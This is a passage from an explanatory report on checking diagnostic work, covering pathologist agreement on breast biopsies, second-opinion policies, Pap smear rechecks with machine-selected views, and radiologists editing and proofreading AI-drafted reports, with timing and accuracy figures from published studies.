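Pathologists often make the final diagnosis of cancer, so there may be no better test to settle their disagreements. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) measured how often pathologists agree. The researchers prepared slides from 240 breast biopsies and asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 each. Three well-known experts had separately diagnosed every slide and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

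The pathologists matched the reference 75.3% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the diagnosis. The hardest was atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of getting it.

| Reference diagnosis | Pathologists who agreed | Experts who agreed before meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 97% |
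| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

The experts initially all agreed on the diagnosis for only 75% of the slides. Elmore and colleagues also point out that there is no evidence that the experts' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes any better than the other pathologists' do. A pathologist who disagreed with the reference diagnosis on a case of atypia may therefore not have made a mistake that matters to the patient.

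According to an editorial published with the study and quoted in CLP's *Study examines diagnostic accuracy of pathologists interpreting breast biopsies*, one reason for the disagreement is that breast tissue changes gradually from normal to cancerous. Doctors need a definite category to decide on treatment, so each pathologist has to choose where to put the boundary.

Radiologists have this problem too. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, several radiologists looked for six findings on 1,100 chest X-rays. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on fractures was 0.51 between individual readers and 0.74 between separate panels of three that discussed their disagreements. The researchers attribute most disagreements about fractures to one reader overlooking them, which a colleague can correct by pointing them out.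 For fluid in the lungs, readers mainly differed over how much counts as abnormal, and agreement was 0.23 between individuals and only 0.44 between panels.

The 75.3% figure makes everyday pathology look worse than it is. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but accounts for only 4% to 10% of real breast biopsies. Pathologists also normally examine several slides, order extra stains and ask colleagues, but the study allowed none of this. AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, repeats the warning that the difficult slides may have exaggerated the error rate. It also reports the editorial's advice that pathologists routinely consult colleagues about difficult cases.

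### Which samples to re-read

Kuijpers and colleagues cite studies of second opinions on tissue samples that found major disagreements in 2% to 28% of cases, depending mainly on the organ. For cancers of the female reproductive organs, *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* gives a range of 0.6% to 13.5% for discrepancies that changed treatment.

The value of a second opinion also depends on the quality of the first diagnosis. *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital* reports that a cancer hospital in Eastern India found major disagreements in 17% of 700 cases, compared with 6.3% and 2.2% at two American centres. The hospital's staff attribute this to wide differences in the quality of diagnostic services in the region. An hour of a specialist's time therefore catches more errors where the first reader is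 worse, just as checking an unreliable AI turns up more errors than checking a good one.

The American Society for Clinical Pathology recommends considering a second opinion for critical cases, for types of case that often cause problems, and when the patient's doctor asks for one. About two thirds of American laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of these policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive breast cancer, on which pathologists already agree 96% of the time. But regardless of policy, pathologists wanted a second opinion for 66% of the slides they diagnosed as atypia and only 20% of those they diagnosed as invasive cancer, according to *Characteristics associated with requests by pathologists for second opinions*.

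*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) used the 115 pathologists' diagnoses to simulate different policies for second opinions. In the simulations, a third pathologist decided when the first two disagreed.

| Slides that get a second opinion | Diagnoses that differ from the reference |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
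| Those first diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those where the pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, using only pathologists who see many breast biopsies | 14.3% |

Getting second opinions when pathologists had doubts or existing policies required them gave about five sixths of the benefit of re-reading every slide. Re-reading only invasive cancers barely helped, and the small improvement could have been chance. This policy was not especially inefficient, since it took about 13 second opinions to bring each diagnosis into line with the reference, compared with 15 when every slide was re-read, but it left most disagreements unresolved. It may still be sensible, because someone wrongly told that they have invasive cancer could have major treatment unnecessarily. For atypia, at least 34% of diagnoses differed from the reference under every policy.

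*Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) applied the results to the mix of biopsies in the United States. In that mix, 92.2% of first diagnoses would match the reference, rising to 95.1% if every biopsy had a second opinion. Each extra match would take about 34 second opinions, more than twice as many as in the test, because most real biopsies are easier to diagnose.

The cheapest policy in that analysis was to re-read only biopsies first diagnosed as atypia, carcinoma in situ or invasive cancer. It cut the share of women treated too aggressively from 4.7% to 1.8%. It also reduced the total cost of care in the following year from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion, because preventing unnecessary treatment saved more than the second opinions cost. But the policy leaves benign diagnoses unchecked, just as re-reading only abnormal mammograms leaves normal ones unchecked. Undertreatment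 was lowest when every biopsy had a second opinion.

Sending experts only the cases that the first reader doubts also misses errors. Among samples that nobody had sent to the experts, Kuijpers and colleagues found 1,234 with a clear later result from solid tissue. The tissue contradicted the first diagnosis in 291 of them. The experts then re-read 100 such cases from one laboratory without seeing the original diagnosis. They gave the same diagnosis as the first pathologist in 57 and one that matched the tissue in 17. In the other 26, they called the cells atypical or said the sample couldn't support a diagnosis.

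So although the experts were right in 21 of 22 disagreements, they would have questioned only 43% of these wrong diagnoses. Some of the rest may have been impossible to catch, since a needle can miss a tumour and collect only healthy cells. The first pathologists had probably felt sure of all 100, so a laboratory that sends only doubtful cases for a second opinion would have sent none of them.

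## Quick rechecks and machine-selected views of Pap smears

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer routinely recheck slides that nobody had doubts about. For a Pap smear, a nurse or doctor takes cells from a woman's cervix and the laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A trained screener then searches thousands of cells under a microscope for a few that look abnormal. The aim is to find precancerous changes so doctors can treat them before cancer develops. In England in 2008–09, only about 6.7% of the 3.6 million women screened got an abnormal result.

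Senior staff examine the slides that a screener flags, so they can catch false alarms. But to confirm that a slide the screener called negative really is negative, someone has to search all of it again, as with a clear X-ray. Laboratories have tried to reduce this work by searching faster or by having a machine pick out the parts of the slide that a person should look at.

### A full look at some slides or a quick look at all

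According to *Informatics applied to cytology* (Pantanowitz, Hornish and Goulart, 2008), American laboratories must recheck a random 10% of negative slides, plus some from women at high risk. British laboratories gave every negative slide a second look of about 60 seconds. *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) reports that this was the preferred method in British guidance because studies had found that it prevented missed cases at least as well as rechecking 10% of them at normal speed.

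The American rule can catch at most about 10% of the slides that screeners wrongly call negative, and probably catches far fewer. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) cites a trial in which full rechecks caught only 30% of missed slides when even doubtful cells counted as abnormal, and none when only more serious changes counted. At the 30% rate, rechecking a tenth of the slides would find 3% of the misses.

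In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) timed full readings and quick reviews at a laboratory in Manchester. A full reading took about 5.4 minutes and a quick review about 1.65, so V/C is about 0.31. An hour of full rechecks therefore finds more missed slides than an hour of quick ones only if a full recheck is more than 3.2 times as likely to catch each miss. This is impossible if quick rechecks catch more than 31% of missed slides. For a 60-second recheck, this threshold is 19%.

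Pantanowitz and colleagues say that several studies have found the quick look at every slide more efficient, but that it may be impractical for a laboratory with many slides or few staff. At a minute per slide, it takes about 17 hours for every 1,000 negative slides, compared with 9 hours for a full look at 100 of them.

In the larger group of slides in the Manchester study, first readers called 42,826 negative. Laboratory staff later reclassified 176 of these as abnormal, presumably because of the quick review, and 15 of them had high-grade changes. That works out to just under seven hours of quick review per abnormal slide and nearly 80 hours per high-grade slide.

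### Measuring what the checkers miss

A laboratory that rechecks only negative slides can't tell how many abnormal ones the checker also missed. Suppose there are 100 abnormal slides and the first reader finds 80. If a recheck of every negative slide catches 30% of the other 20, it finds 6. The laboratory then knows of 86 abnormal slides and calculates the first reader's sensitivity as 93%, when it is 80%. Renshaw and colleagues say that most American laboratories report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies find a true sensitivity of around 80%.

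The McGill University Health Center in Montreal avoided this problem by doing the quick look first. Screeners spent 45 to 90 seconds on each of 51,792 smears and recorded whether it needed review. A different screener then read each smear in full without knowing the first opinion, and a pathologist settled any disagreement. Because the abnormal slides had not been removed beforehand, the laboratory could count how many of them the quick look caught.

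Suppose the full readings find 90 abnormal slides and the quick look had flagged 45 of them. The quick look also flagged 5 abnormal slides that the full readings missed. If it catches half of all abnormal slides, the full readings probably missed about 10, for a sensitivity of roughly 90%. Using this kind of correction, Renshaw and colleagues estimated that the laboratory's full readings had a sensitivity of 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%.

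The method assumes that a slide missed in the full reading is no harder to spot in the quick look than any other abnormal slide. If some slides are hard for everyone, the true sensitivity is lower than the estimate.

A laboratory can also measure its checkers by mixing slides already known to be abnormal into their work. Castanon reports that at least two laboratories did this with the slides awaiting quick review when the Welsh screening programme began in 1999. The share of these abnormal slides that a checker flags is a direct estimate of the catch rate, but a precise estimate requires many slides. A checker who finds 40 out of 50 has an estimated catch rate of 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Obvious cancers would make the checkers look better than they are, so a laboratory would learn more by using slides that an earlier screener had missed.

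### Limits on a day's work

To protect accuracy, American rules limit a screener to 100 slides a day and 12.5 an hour, or one every 4.8 minutes. Pantanowitz and colleagues say that each screener should also have a personal maximum, based on their accuracy at the pace they work. Laboratory software can enforce the limits by blocking further results from anyone who has reached them.

British guidance instead limits screeners to five hours a day at the microscope, with a complete break at least every two hours. Screeners in Manchester read about 40 slides a day in full, well under half the American maximum. Both kinds of limit stop a laboratory from overworking its screeners, but neither shows whether they are catching the abnormal slides.

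### Views chosen by a machine

By the 2000s, laboratories could buy machines that scanned each slide and chose the places most likely to contain abnormal cells. The ThinPrep Imaging System showed the screener 22 small areas, called fields of view, and a rival system, FocalPoint, showed 10. If any of these areas looked abnormal, the screener searched the whole slide. Otherwise the screener could call the slide negative after seeing only a small part of it.

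MAVARIC was a randomised trial of both systems. Between 2006 and 2009, researchers assigned 72,837 slides from Greater Manchester to be read either by hand alone or both by hand and with a machine. Staff reading by one method didn't know the result of the other. For the 48,271 slides read both ways, staff based the woman's care on the worse result.

The main outcome was how many biopsy-confirmed lesions of grade 2 or worse each method detected. These are precancerous changes serious enough to treat, plus a few cancers.

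| | By hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Serious lesions detected, out of 707 | 660 | 608 |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| Slides read per hour | 9 | 19–20 |
| Slides read per day | 40–42 | 66–75 |
| Staff cost per slide | £2.63–2.81 | £1.46–1.75 |
| Preparation and equipment per slide | £2.97 | £3.85 |
| Total cost per serious lesion found | £2,838 | £2,892 |

Screeners detected 8% fewer serious lesions with the machine than without it (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%). They read more than twice as many slides an hour with it, but their daily output rose by only 60% to 80%. The extra slides meant they spent more of the day on quick reviews, which the machine didn't speed up. Most of the money saved on staff went to the equipment.

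Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing machine-assisted reading. They estimated that with it, there would be 72 cervical cancers instead of 69 over the lifetimes of 10,000 women, and 13 deaths instead of 12. Machine-assisted reading did better when they also counted the effect of false alarms on women's quality of life, because it caused slightly fewer false alarms, but they considered that result very uncertain.

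### What the machine doesn't show

A screener who looks only at the fields the machine selects can't catch abnormal cells anywhere else on the slide. If the machine shows abnormal cells on 95% of abnormal slides and the screener recognises them 90% of the time, together they find 85.5% of those slides. Even a perfect screener would find only 95%.

In Manchester, though, this was the less common kind of error. The researchers re-examined 61 slides from women with serious lesions that machine-assisted reading had missed. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells and the screener hadn't recognised them. In the other 15, the reviewers saw nothing abnormal in the fields the machine chose, so it had probably failed to find the cells.

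Boredom may be part of the reason. All five screeners who used the machines strongly agreed that the work was more monotonous than reading by hand, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading by hand. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology*, a review of the technology, says instead that such systems reduce fatigue and make the job more satisfying. Five people are too few to settle the question, but they had used the machines for nearly three years.

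Negative slides still got a quick review of the whole slide, which gave the laboratory some protection against cells that the machine failed to show. Of the slides read both ways, 232 went from negative to abnormal after the first machine-assisted reading, compared with 176 after the first reading by hand. The quick review therefore seems to have made up for some of the machine's misses, and the 8% loss would probably have been larger without it.

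FocalPoint could also set aside the slides least likely to be abnormal, so that nobody would have to read them. It marked 22% of slides this way, and they contained 10 of the 321 serious lesions (3.1%) found among the slides it had ranked. Among routine screening samples alone, they contained 2 of 222. In quick reviews of the slides it had set aside, reviewers flagged 26, but none of those women turned out to have more than a minor lesion.

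So letting the machine clear the easiest fifth of slides was safer than letting it select the views that people examined on the rest, though clearing slides saved less work. Wales adopted the clearing feature in 2012, and staff then had to check only about 20% of the slides that the machine classified as negative.

Machine-selected views helped in a smaller study by Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging*. One inexperienced doctor read 1,500 slides by hand, then read them again using the 22 fields ThinPrep selects on each slide. The doctor's sensitivity rose from 62.5% by hand to 80% with the machine, and each slide took 30% less time. A beginner who often overlooks abnormal cells may well gain more from being shown where to look than an experienced screener.

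However, the study included only 56 abnormal slides and judged the doctor against other people's readings instead of biopsies. The machine at first rejected about 300 slides, often because of air bubbles. It still rejected about 70 after they were cleaned, and the researchers replaced those with others. A laboratory would have to read such slides by hand.

### Newer AI systems

More recent systems, like the newer mammogram software, learn from large numbers of examples. Bao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, describe a programme for about 700,000 women in Hubei province, China. The AI scored the cells on each slide and displayed the 20 most suspicious images. Technicians classified the slides that the AI flagged as abnormal and quickly reviewed the rest.

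Cytologists, who specialise in examining cells, then re-read all 34,738 abnormal slides and a random sample of 63,811 normal ones, mixed together, without seeing the earlier results. They agreed that 99.1% of the normal slides were normal. Of the 578 they called abnormal, they put 513 in the mildest category. At that rate, they would have called about 5,800 of the programme's roughly 640,000 normal slides abnormal.

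Bao and colleagues report that AI-assisted reading was 5.8 percentage points more sensitive than the cytologists for serious lesions, with slightly lower specificity. The comparison somewhat favours the AI because cytologists re-read every slide that AI-assisted reading had classified as abnormal but only about a tenth of the others. The study was therefore much less likely to find serious lesions that the AI had missed. It found one, which represents about ten in the whole programme. Correcting for this reduces the AI's advantage in sensitivity to about five points, though a correction based on one case is very uncertain. Women whose slides both methods classified as normal had no biopsy, so the true sensitivity of either method is unknown. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the system.

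Machine assistance lowered sensitivity in Manchester but apparently raised it in Hubei. Better software may explain the difference, but the Hubei cytologists may also have been less accurate than the Manchester screeners, who worked in a long-established programme with routine rechecks.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system*, measured how much time an AI called AICyte can save. A pathologist with 20 years of experience read 485 slides under a microscope and took an average of 137 seconds per slide. At least a month later, the same pathologist judged them from 20 images of each, chosen by AICyte, and averaged 44 seconds. Two colleagues who used only the AI's images averaged 43 and 40 seconds.

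That makes V/C about 0.32, almost the same as for the quick reviews in Manchester. But the Manchester reviewers skimmed the whole slide, while the pathologist with AICyte saw only what the AI had selected. The pathologist's two diagnoses matched on 83% of the slides. Some of the differences would have arisen without the AI, since pathologists don't always give the same diagnosis when they read a slide twice.

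The three pathologists' majority diagnosis with AICyte missed no serious lesion among the 264 women who had biopsies. This is encouraging because the study focused on abnormal glandular cells, which are rare and hard to recognise. But 59% of the slides were abnormal, compared with a few per cent in ordinary screening, so the pathologists had good reason to expect abnormal cells. The study can't show whether they would still notice such cells after an hour of normal images.

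At 44 seconds a slide, a pathologist could read about 80 an hour, more than six times the American limit for reading by hand. American guidelines allow higher limits when a computer has selected the fields, because the screener has less to look at. But most of the errors on the re-examined Manchester slides involved cells that the screener had been shown, so having less area to search doesn't necessarily make it safe to read faster.

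### When computer assistance pays

Whether these systems are worth buying also depends on how many harmless lesions they flag. *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology* (Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues, 2024) simulated the Dutch screening programme with ThinPrep's 22 fields. It compared 198 scenarios, varying how much money the system saved per test and how often it detected minor and severe lesions.

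Computer assistance was cost-effective in every scenario where it saved at least €6 per test or flagged fewer minor lesions than reading by hand. With smaller savings, it could lose its advantage by flagging more of them:

| Saving per test | Not cost-effective if detection of minor lesions rises by |
|---|---|
| None | any amount tested (2% or more) |
| €2 | 4% or more |
| €4 | 6% or more |
| €6 or more | no increase tested (up to 10%) |

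Minor lesions often need no treatment, but a woman who has one may still have further examinations and worry about the result. A system that finds more minor lesions can therefore cost more without improving anyone's health.

The model leaves out the main risk found in Manchester, that machine-assisted reading could miss severe lesions more often than manual reading. Olthof and colleagues assumed that it would detect at least as many severe lesions, and up to 4% more. In MAVARIC, it detected 5% fewer lesions of grade 3 or worse. The Dutch results therefore apply only if a laboratory first establishes that its system doesn't miss more of these lesions than manual reading does.

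The Netherlands has also reduced the number of slides to be read. Since 2017 its programme has first tested women for the types of human papillomavirus (HPV) that cause nearly all cervical cancers, and examined cells only from women who have the virus. Wales made the same change in 2018. According to Castanon, there is strong evidence that testing for the virus first protects women better than starting with a smear, and laboratories with so few slides to read may no longer need quick reviews or machines that set slides aside.

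## Radiologists edit reports drafted by AI

The machines that pick out parts of a Pap smear save some of the searching. Other AI systems save writing by drafting a whole report from the images for a radiologist to correct and sign.

To report a scan, a radiologist searches the images, decides what the findings mean, and writes or dictates the report. An AI draft can eliminate most of the writing, but the radiologist still has to search the images to check whether the draft omits anything.

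Suppose an X-ray takes 180 seconds to report: 100 for searching, 20 for deciding and 60 for writing. Reading a draft takes 15 seconds. A radiologist who searches as carefully as before then needs at least 135 seconds, even if the draft is perfect, which makes V/C 0.75. Better AI cannot make the work more than a third faster. If a draft saves much more than a quarter of the reporting time, either writing was a bigger part of the job than in this example or the radiologist is searching less.

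### Where the time goes

*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of eight readers as they reported 35 chest X-rays of intensive-care patients. Each reader reported the X-rays three times, first by typing in their own words, then by filling in a template with a fixed list of findings, and finally by correcting a template that an AI had filled in. Four readers were trainee radiologists who had each reported well over a thousand chest X-rays, and the other four were beginners.

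| Seconds per X-ray | Own words | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced readers, total | 62 | 24 | 19 |
| Experienced readers, looking at the X-ray | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Beginners, total | 114 | 51 | 31 |
| Beginners, looking at the X-ray | 28.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |

(The eye tracker counted only the moments when the eyes rested on the image, so these times are much shorter than the totals.)

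For the experienced readers, the empty template accounted for 39 of the 43 seconds saved. The AI draft saved about 5 more, which could have been chance. They looked at the X-ray for roughly as long with each reporting method, so they seem to have saved time on writing rather than on searching the image. Radiologists who dictate have less writing time to save than these readers, who typed.

With the AI's answers in front of them, the beginners looked at the X-ray for less than a third as long as when they wrote their own reports. Their agreement with a panel of experts still rose, from 0.54 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, because the AI was better than they were, scoring 0.81 alone. The experienced readers also ended at 0.71, so on balance both groups' corrections made the AI's answers worse. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, at least two weeks apart, so practice may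 explain some of the gains. Readers using the template paid less attention to the tops of the lungs, which it didn't cover.

### Drafts in a working hospital system

The largest timed study comes from Northwestern University's hospitals around Chicago, where an AI drafted a report within seconds of an X-ray being taken. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using these drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had access to the AI. The average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8.

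The 159.8 seconds include both checking the draft and correcting it. If we treat a correction as redoing part of the report, they correspond to V + rC in the break-even rule. This total is 84% of C, so the drafts save time, but they make reporting only 1.18 times as fast. If the corrections took as much time as redoing one report in ten, V alone would be about 74% of C, and drafts that needed no corrections would make reporting about 1.3 times as fast. In OpenAI's office tasks, review took only 27% as long as doing the work.

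The saving of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. The researchers also report a total saving of just over 63 hours, which averages only 19 seconds per X-ray. The two averages probably differ because the statistical model weights chest and other X-rays equally, although 82% were of the chest and those take less time to report.

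Radiologists edited the drafts heavily, adding, deleting or replacing 31 words for every 100 in the draft for a typical chest X-ray, and 63 for other X-rays. Yet the researchers found no evidence that drafts saved less time on the other X-rays. Many of the edits may have changed only the phrasing, so the amount of editing is a poor guide to how often the AI was wrong.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Radiologists without access to the drafts didn't get faster over the same period, which makes a general speedup an unlikely explanation. But those with access chose when to use a draft. If they used drafts mainly for simple X-rays, or ignored the ones that looked bad, the drafts save less time than the study found.

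Colleagues reviewed 800 reports, half of them written with AI drafts, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy. A review of this size would probably reveal a large drop in quality but not a small rise in serious misses. If drafts had raised the share of reports with a serious miss from 2% to 3%, reviewers would have expected about 8 in one group and 12 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. These similar counts are reassuring, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

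Another part of the study shows that AI drafts can omit urgent findings. The AI ran in the background on 97,651 X-rays while the researchers looked for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. Radiologists reported 33. In 9 of these cases, the AI's draft reported no significant collapse. The radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so these were not glaring errors. Still, a radiologist who edited only the wording of those drafts would have signed nine reports that wrongly ruled out a significant collapse. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and general healthcare, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to catch.

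### Trials on harder scans

CT scans contain hundreds of images and take longer to report than X-rays. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which one radiologist and two trainees reported 20 chest CTs, starting either from a standard template for a normal scan or from a simulated AI draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the scans' original reports and insert one to three errors into half of the drafts.

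The median time fell from 573 seconds to 435. This is a stricter comparison than one with a blank page, because the template already saved some writing. Two readers got faster, one from an average of 717 seconds to 398 and the other from 361 to 322, but the third slowed from 947 to 1,015.

An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that began as AI drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates. Only about 15 of the drafts contained planted errors, too few to show how reliably readers catch them. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, so it drew attention to invented findings but not to missing ones. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

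Larger trials have followed. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's chest X-ray separately, one of them starting from an AI draft. Reports took 120.6 seconds on average with a draft and 147.6 without, a time saving of 18%. The saving was 16% on X-rays with three or more findings. Experts also scored the reports written with AI slightly higher. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised the reports, but the times cover only the juniors' work. If better reports from juniors are quicker to finalise, the full saving was larger.

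Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, timed six radiologists on CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Three were juniors, licensed for less than five years, and three had been licensed for five to ten.

| | Without draft | With draft | Time with draft as a share of time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, juniors | 380 seconds | 272 seconds | 72% |
| Chest, mid-level | 539 seconds | 373 seconds | 69% |
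| Abdomen, juniors | 467 seconds | 392 seconds | 84% |
| Abdomen, mid-level | 443 seconds | 415 seconds | 94% |

The drafts saved less time on abdominal reports because they included more findings that the radiologists would otherwise have missed, such as small kidney cysts, and checking each suggestion took time. Two senior radiologists, who didn't know which reports had used AI, scored the abdominal reports about 11% higher for completeness and 9% higher for accuracy when the author had a draft. For the mid-level radiologists, the draft was much more useful as a second opinion than for the 6% of time it saved.

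Drafts can also slow radiologists down. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies of AI-drafted medical reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. In one study, AI assistance cut the time to read a brain MRI from 61 seconds to 53. But in another, the AI wrote only the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report, from findings a radiologist had already written. Radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing the AI's impressions and 12.2 seconds editing those written by radiologists, and they changed about twice as many words in the AI's. Because an impression is short, a draft saves little writing, and correcting a sentence can easily take a radiologist longer than composing one.

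### Measured times and reported times

The biggest claimed saving on CT comes from times that readers reported themselves. In a preliminary test in *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026), expert radiologists' average time per scan fell by half with AI, from 26.25 minutes to 13.13. The timed CT studies found average savings of 6% to 31%. In a timed MRI study, *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience reported 30 scans in 27.9 minutes with AI and 42.9 without, a saving of 35%.

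People may also misjudge how long they take without AI. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, used computer timestamps from more than 100,000 examinations at a Swiss hospital and found that dictating a report took an average of 15.8 minutes for a chest CT and 17.9 minutes for an abdominal CT. Those figures are well below 26 minutes, though the scans and hospitals were different. Timestamps also include interruptions from colleagues, so the researchers used statistical methods to remove implausible times.

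Physicians don't always find that AI drafts save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians judged AI drafts for 24 patients to be about as good as their own writing, but didn't feel that the drafts saved them time, because they were still responsible for every statement and so checked everything.

### Senior radiologists check trainees' drafts

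Radiologists at teaching hospitals were editing drafts long before AI could write them. A trainee reads the scan and drafts the report, then a senior radiologist looks at the images, corrects the draft and signs it. Northwestern's researchers modelled their system on this routine.

The quality of the draft depends on the trainee's experience. A study of brain and spine imaging summarised by 2 Minute Medicine (2015) found miss rates of 8.6% for residents, who are still training as radiologists, and 4.8% for fellows, who have finished that training and are specialising. At those rates, a senior would find about one miss in every 12 residents' drafts or 21 fellows' drafts. Residents were also more likely than fellows to miss new bleeding and new strokes, which are among the most important findings to catch. Major discrepancies can be much rarer, at one in 55 in the overnight reports discussed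 earlier.

There is less evidence on how much time a trainee's draft saves. *It is About "Time"* (Al Yassin, Salehi Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2018) observed radiologists interpreting 358 brain MRIs, including some that a trainee had already read, and timed image viewing and transcription separately. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologist draft reports may significantly reduce report production time*, the results suggest that having a draft shortens the time needed to produce a report. The study also recorded time spent on teaching. Explaining corrections to a trainee makes checking look slower than it would be with an AI's draft.

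*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* provides a clearer comparison, from British lung cancer screening. Four radiologists read some CT scans alone and others with a specially trained radiographer's reading available, and recorded their own times.

| Radiologist | Alone | With the radiographer's reading | Share of the time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.4 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 69% |
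| B | 8.8 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 70% |
| D | 8.3 minutes | 7.0 minutes | 84% |
| C | 7.0 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 99% |

These shares are close to the 69% to 94% that Wang and colleagues measured with AI drafts. The slowest radiologist saved nearly four minutes per scan and the fastest saved almost nothing. This may be because a fast reader can search a scan about as quickly as they can go through someone else's findings, though with only four radiologists the pattern could be a coincidence. But if radiologists spend most of their time searching, a draft from a skilled person won't save much more time than a draft from an AI.

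### AI as a proofreader

AI can also check reports that people have written. A proofreading AI looks for contradictions, such as a report that describes a tumour in the left lung but puts it in the right lung in the conclusion. The AI reads every report, and a person looks only at the ones it flags.

The difficulty is that few reports contain such errors. Suppose a proofreader flags 90% of the reports with an error and wrongly flags 10% of those without one. How many of its alarms are true depends on how common errors are:

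| Reports with an error, out of 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The proofreader is equally good in every row. Researchers who plant errors in half of their test reports will see mostly true alarms, while a hospital using the same software will see mostly false ones because fewer of its reports contain errors. If only 1% of reports contain an error, the proofreader would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 100 correct reports for half of its alarms to be true.

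Tests on real reports fit this calculation. When researchers ran GPT-4 on 10,000 reports, only 6% of the errors it flagged were real. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this by splitting the job into steps. A small, cheap model first removed dates, headings and other text that had caused false alarms. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, then listed possible errors and, in a separate step, checked each one against the whole report. This last step dismissed, for example, an alarm about a report that described a liver as normal in shape but containing lesions, which is not a contradiction.

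On 1,000 real reports, asking o3 to do everything at once produced 12 true alarms and 179 false ones. The three-step method produced 14 true and 74 false, raising the share of true alarms from 6.3% to 15.9%. The strength of the model also mattered. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, and the share fell to 8.1%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well raise fewer false alarms.

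Radiologists' time costs far more than running the AI. If a radiologist takes a minute to review each flagged report, the three-step method takes 6 minutes of review per error found, compared with 16 for the single step. At the American salary that Kim and colleagues assume, reviewing the 88 reports flagged by the three-step method costs about $417, while running the AI on all 1,000 costs less than $6. The total cost per error found is about $30, compared with $76 for the single step.

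Five false alarms for each true one may be acceptable. German radiologists found only one cancer for every 11 alerts on mammograms, and the alerts were still an efficient way to find cancers. Half of the 18 errors that Kim and colleagues found across three collections of reports were about location in the body, and confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side. However, the researchers warn that radiologists who see too many false alarms may start ignoring them all.

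Nobody reviewed the 900 or so reports that the AI didn't flag, so the study can't tell us its catch rate.

The proofreader also checks only the text, not the images. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour and writes a consistent report describing clear lungs, the text contains no contradiction to flag. The same is true when an AI draft omits the tumour and the radiologist signs it.

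## A hospital system uses AI alerts for lung clots

Other AI systems alert radiologists to a finding on the scan itself, as the German mammogram software did. A large American hospital system has used such alerts for years to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. To look for a clot, doctors order a CT scan with a dye that makes the blood vessels appear bright white, and a radiologist searches hundreds of images for a dark patch inside a vessel.

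*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies 117,063 of these scans, which 389 radiologists at eight sites signed between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

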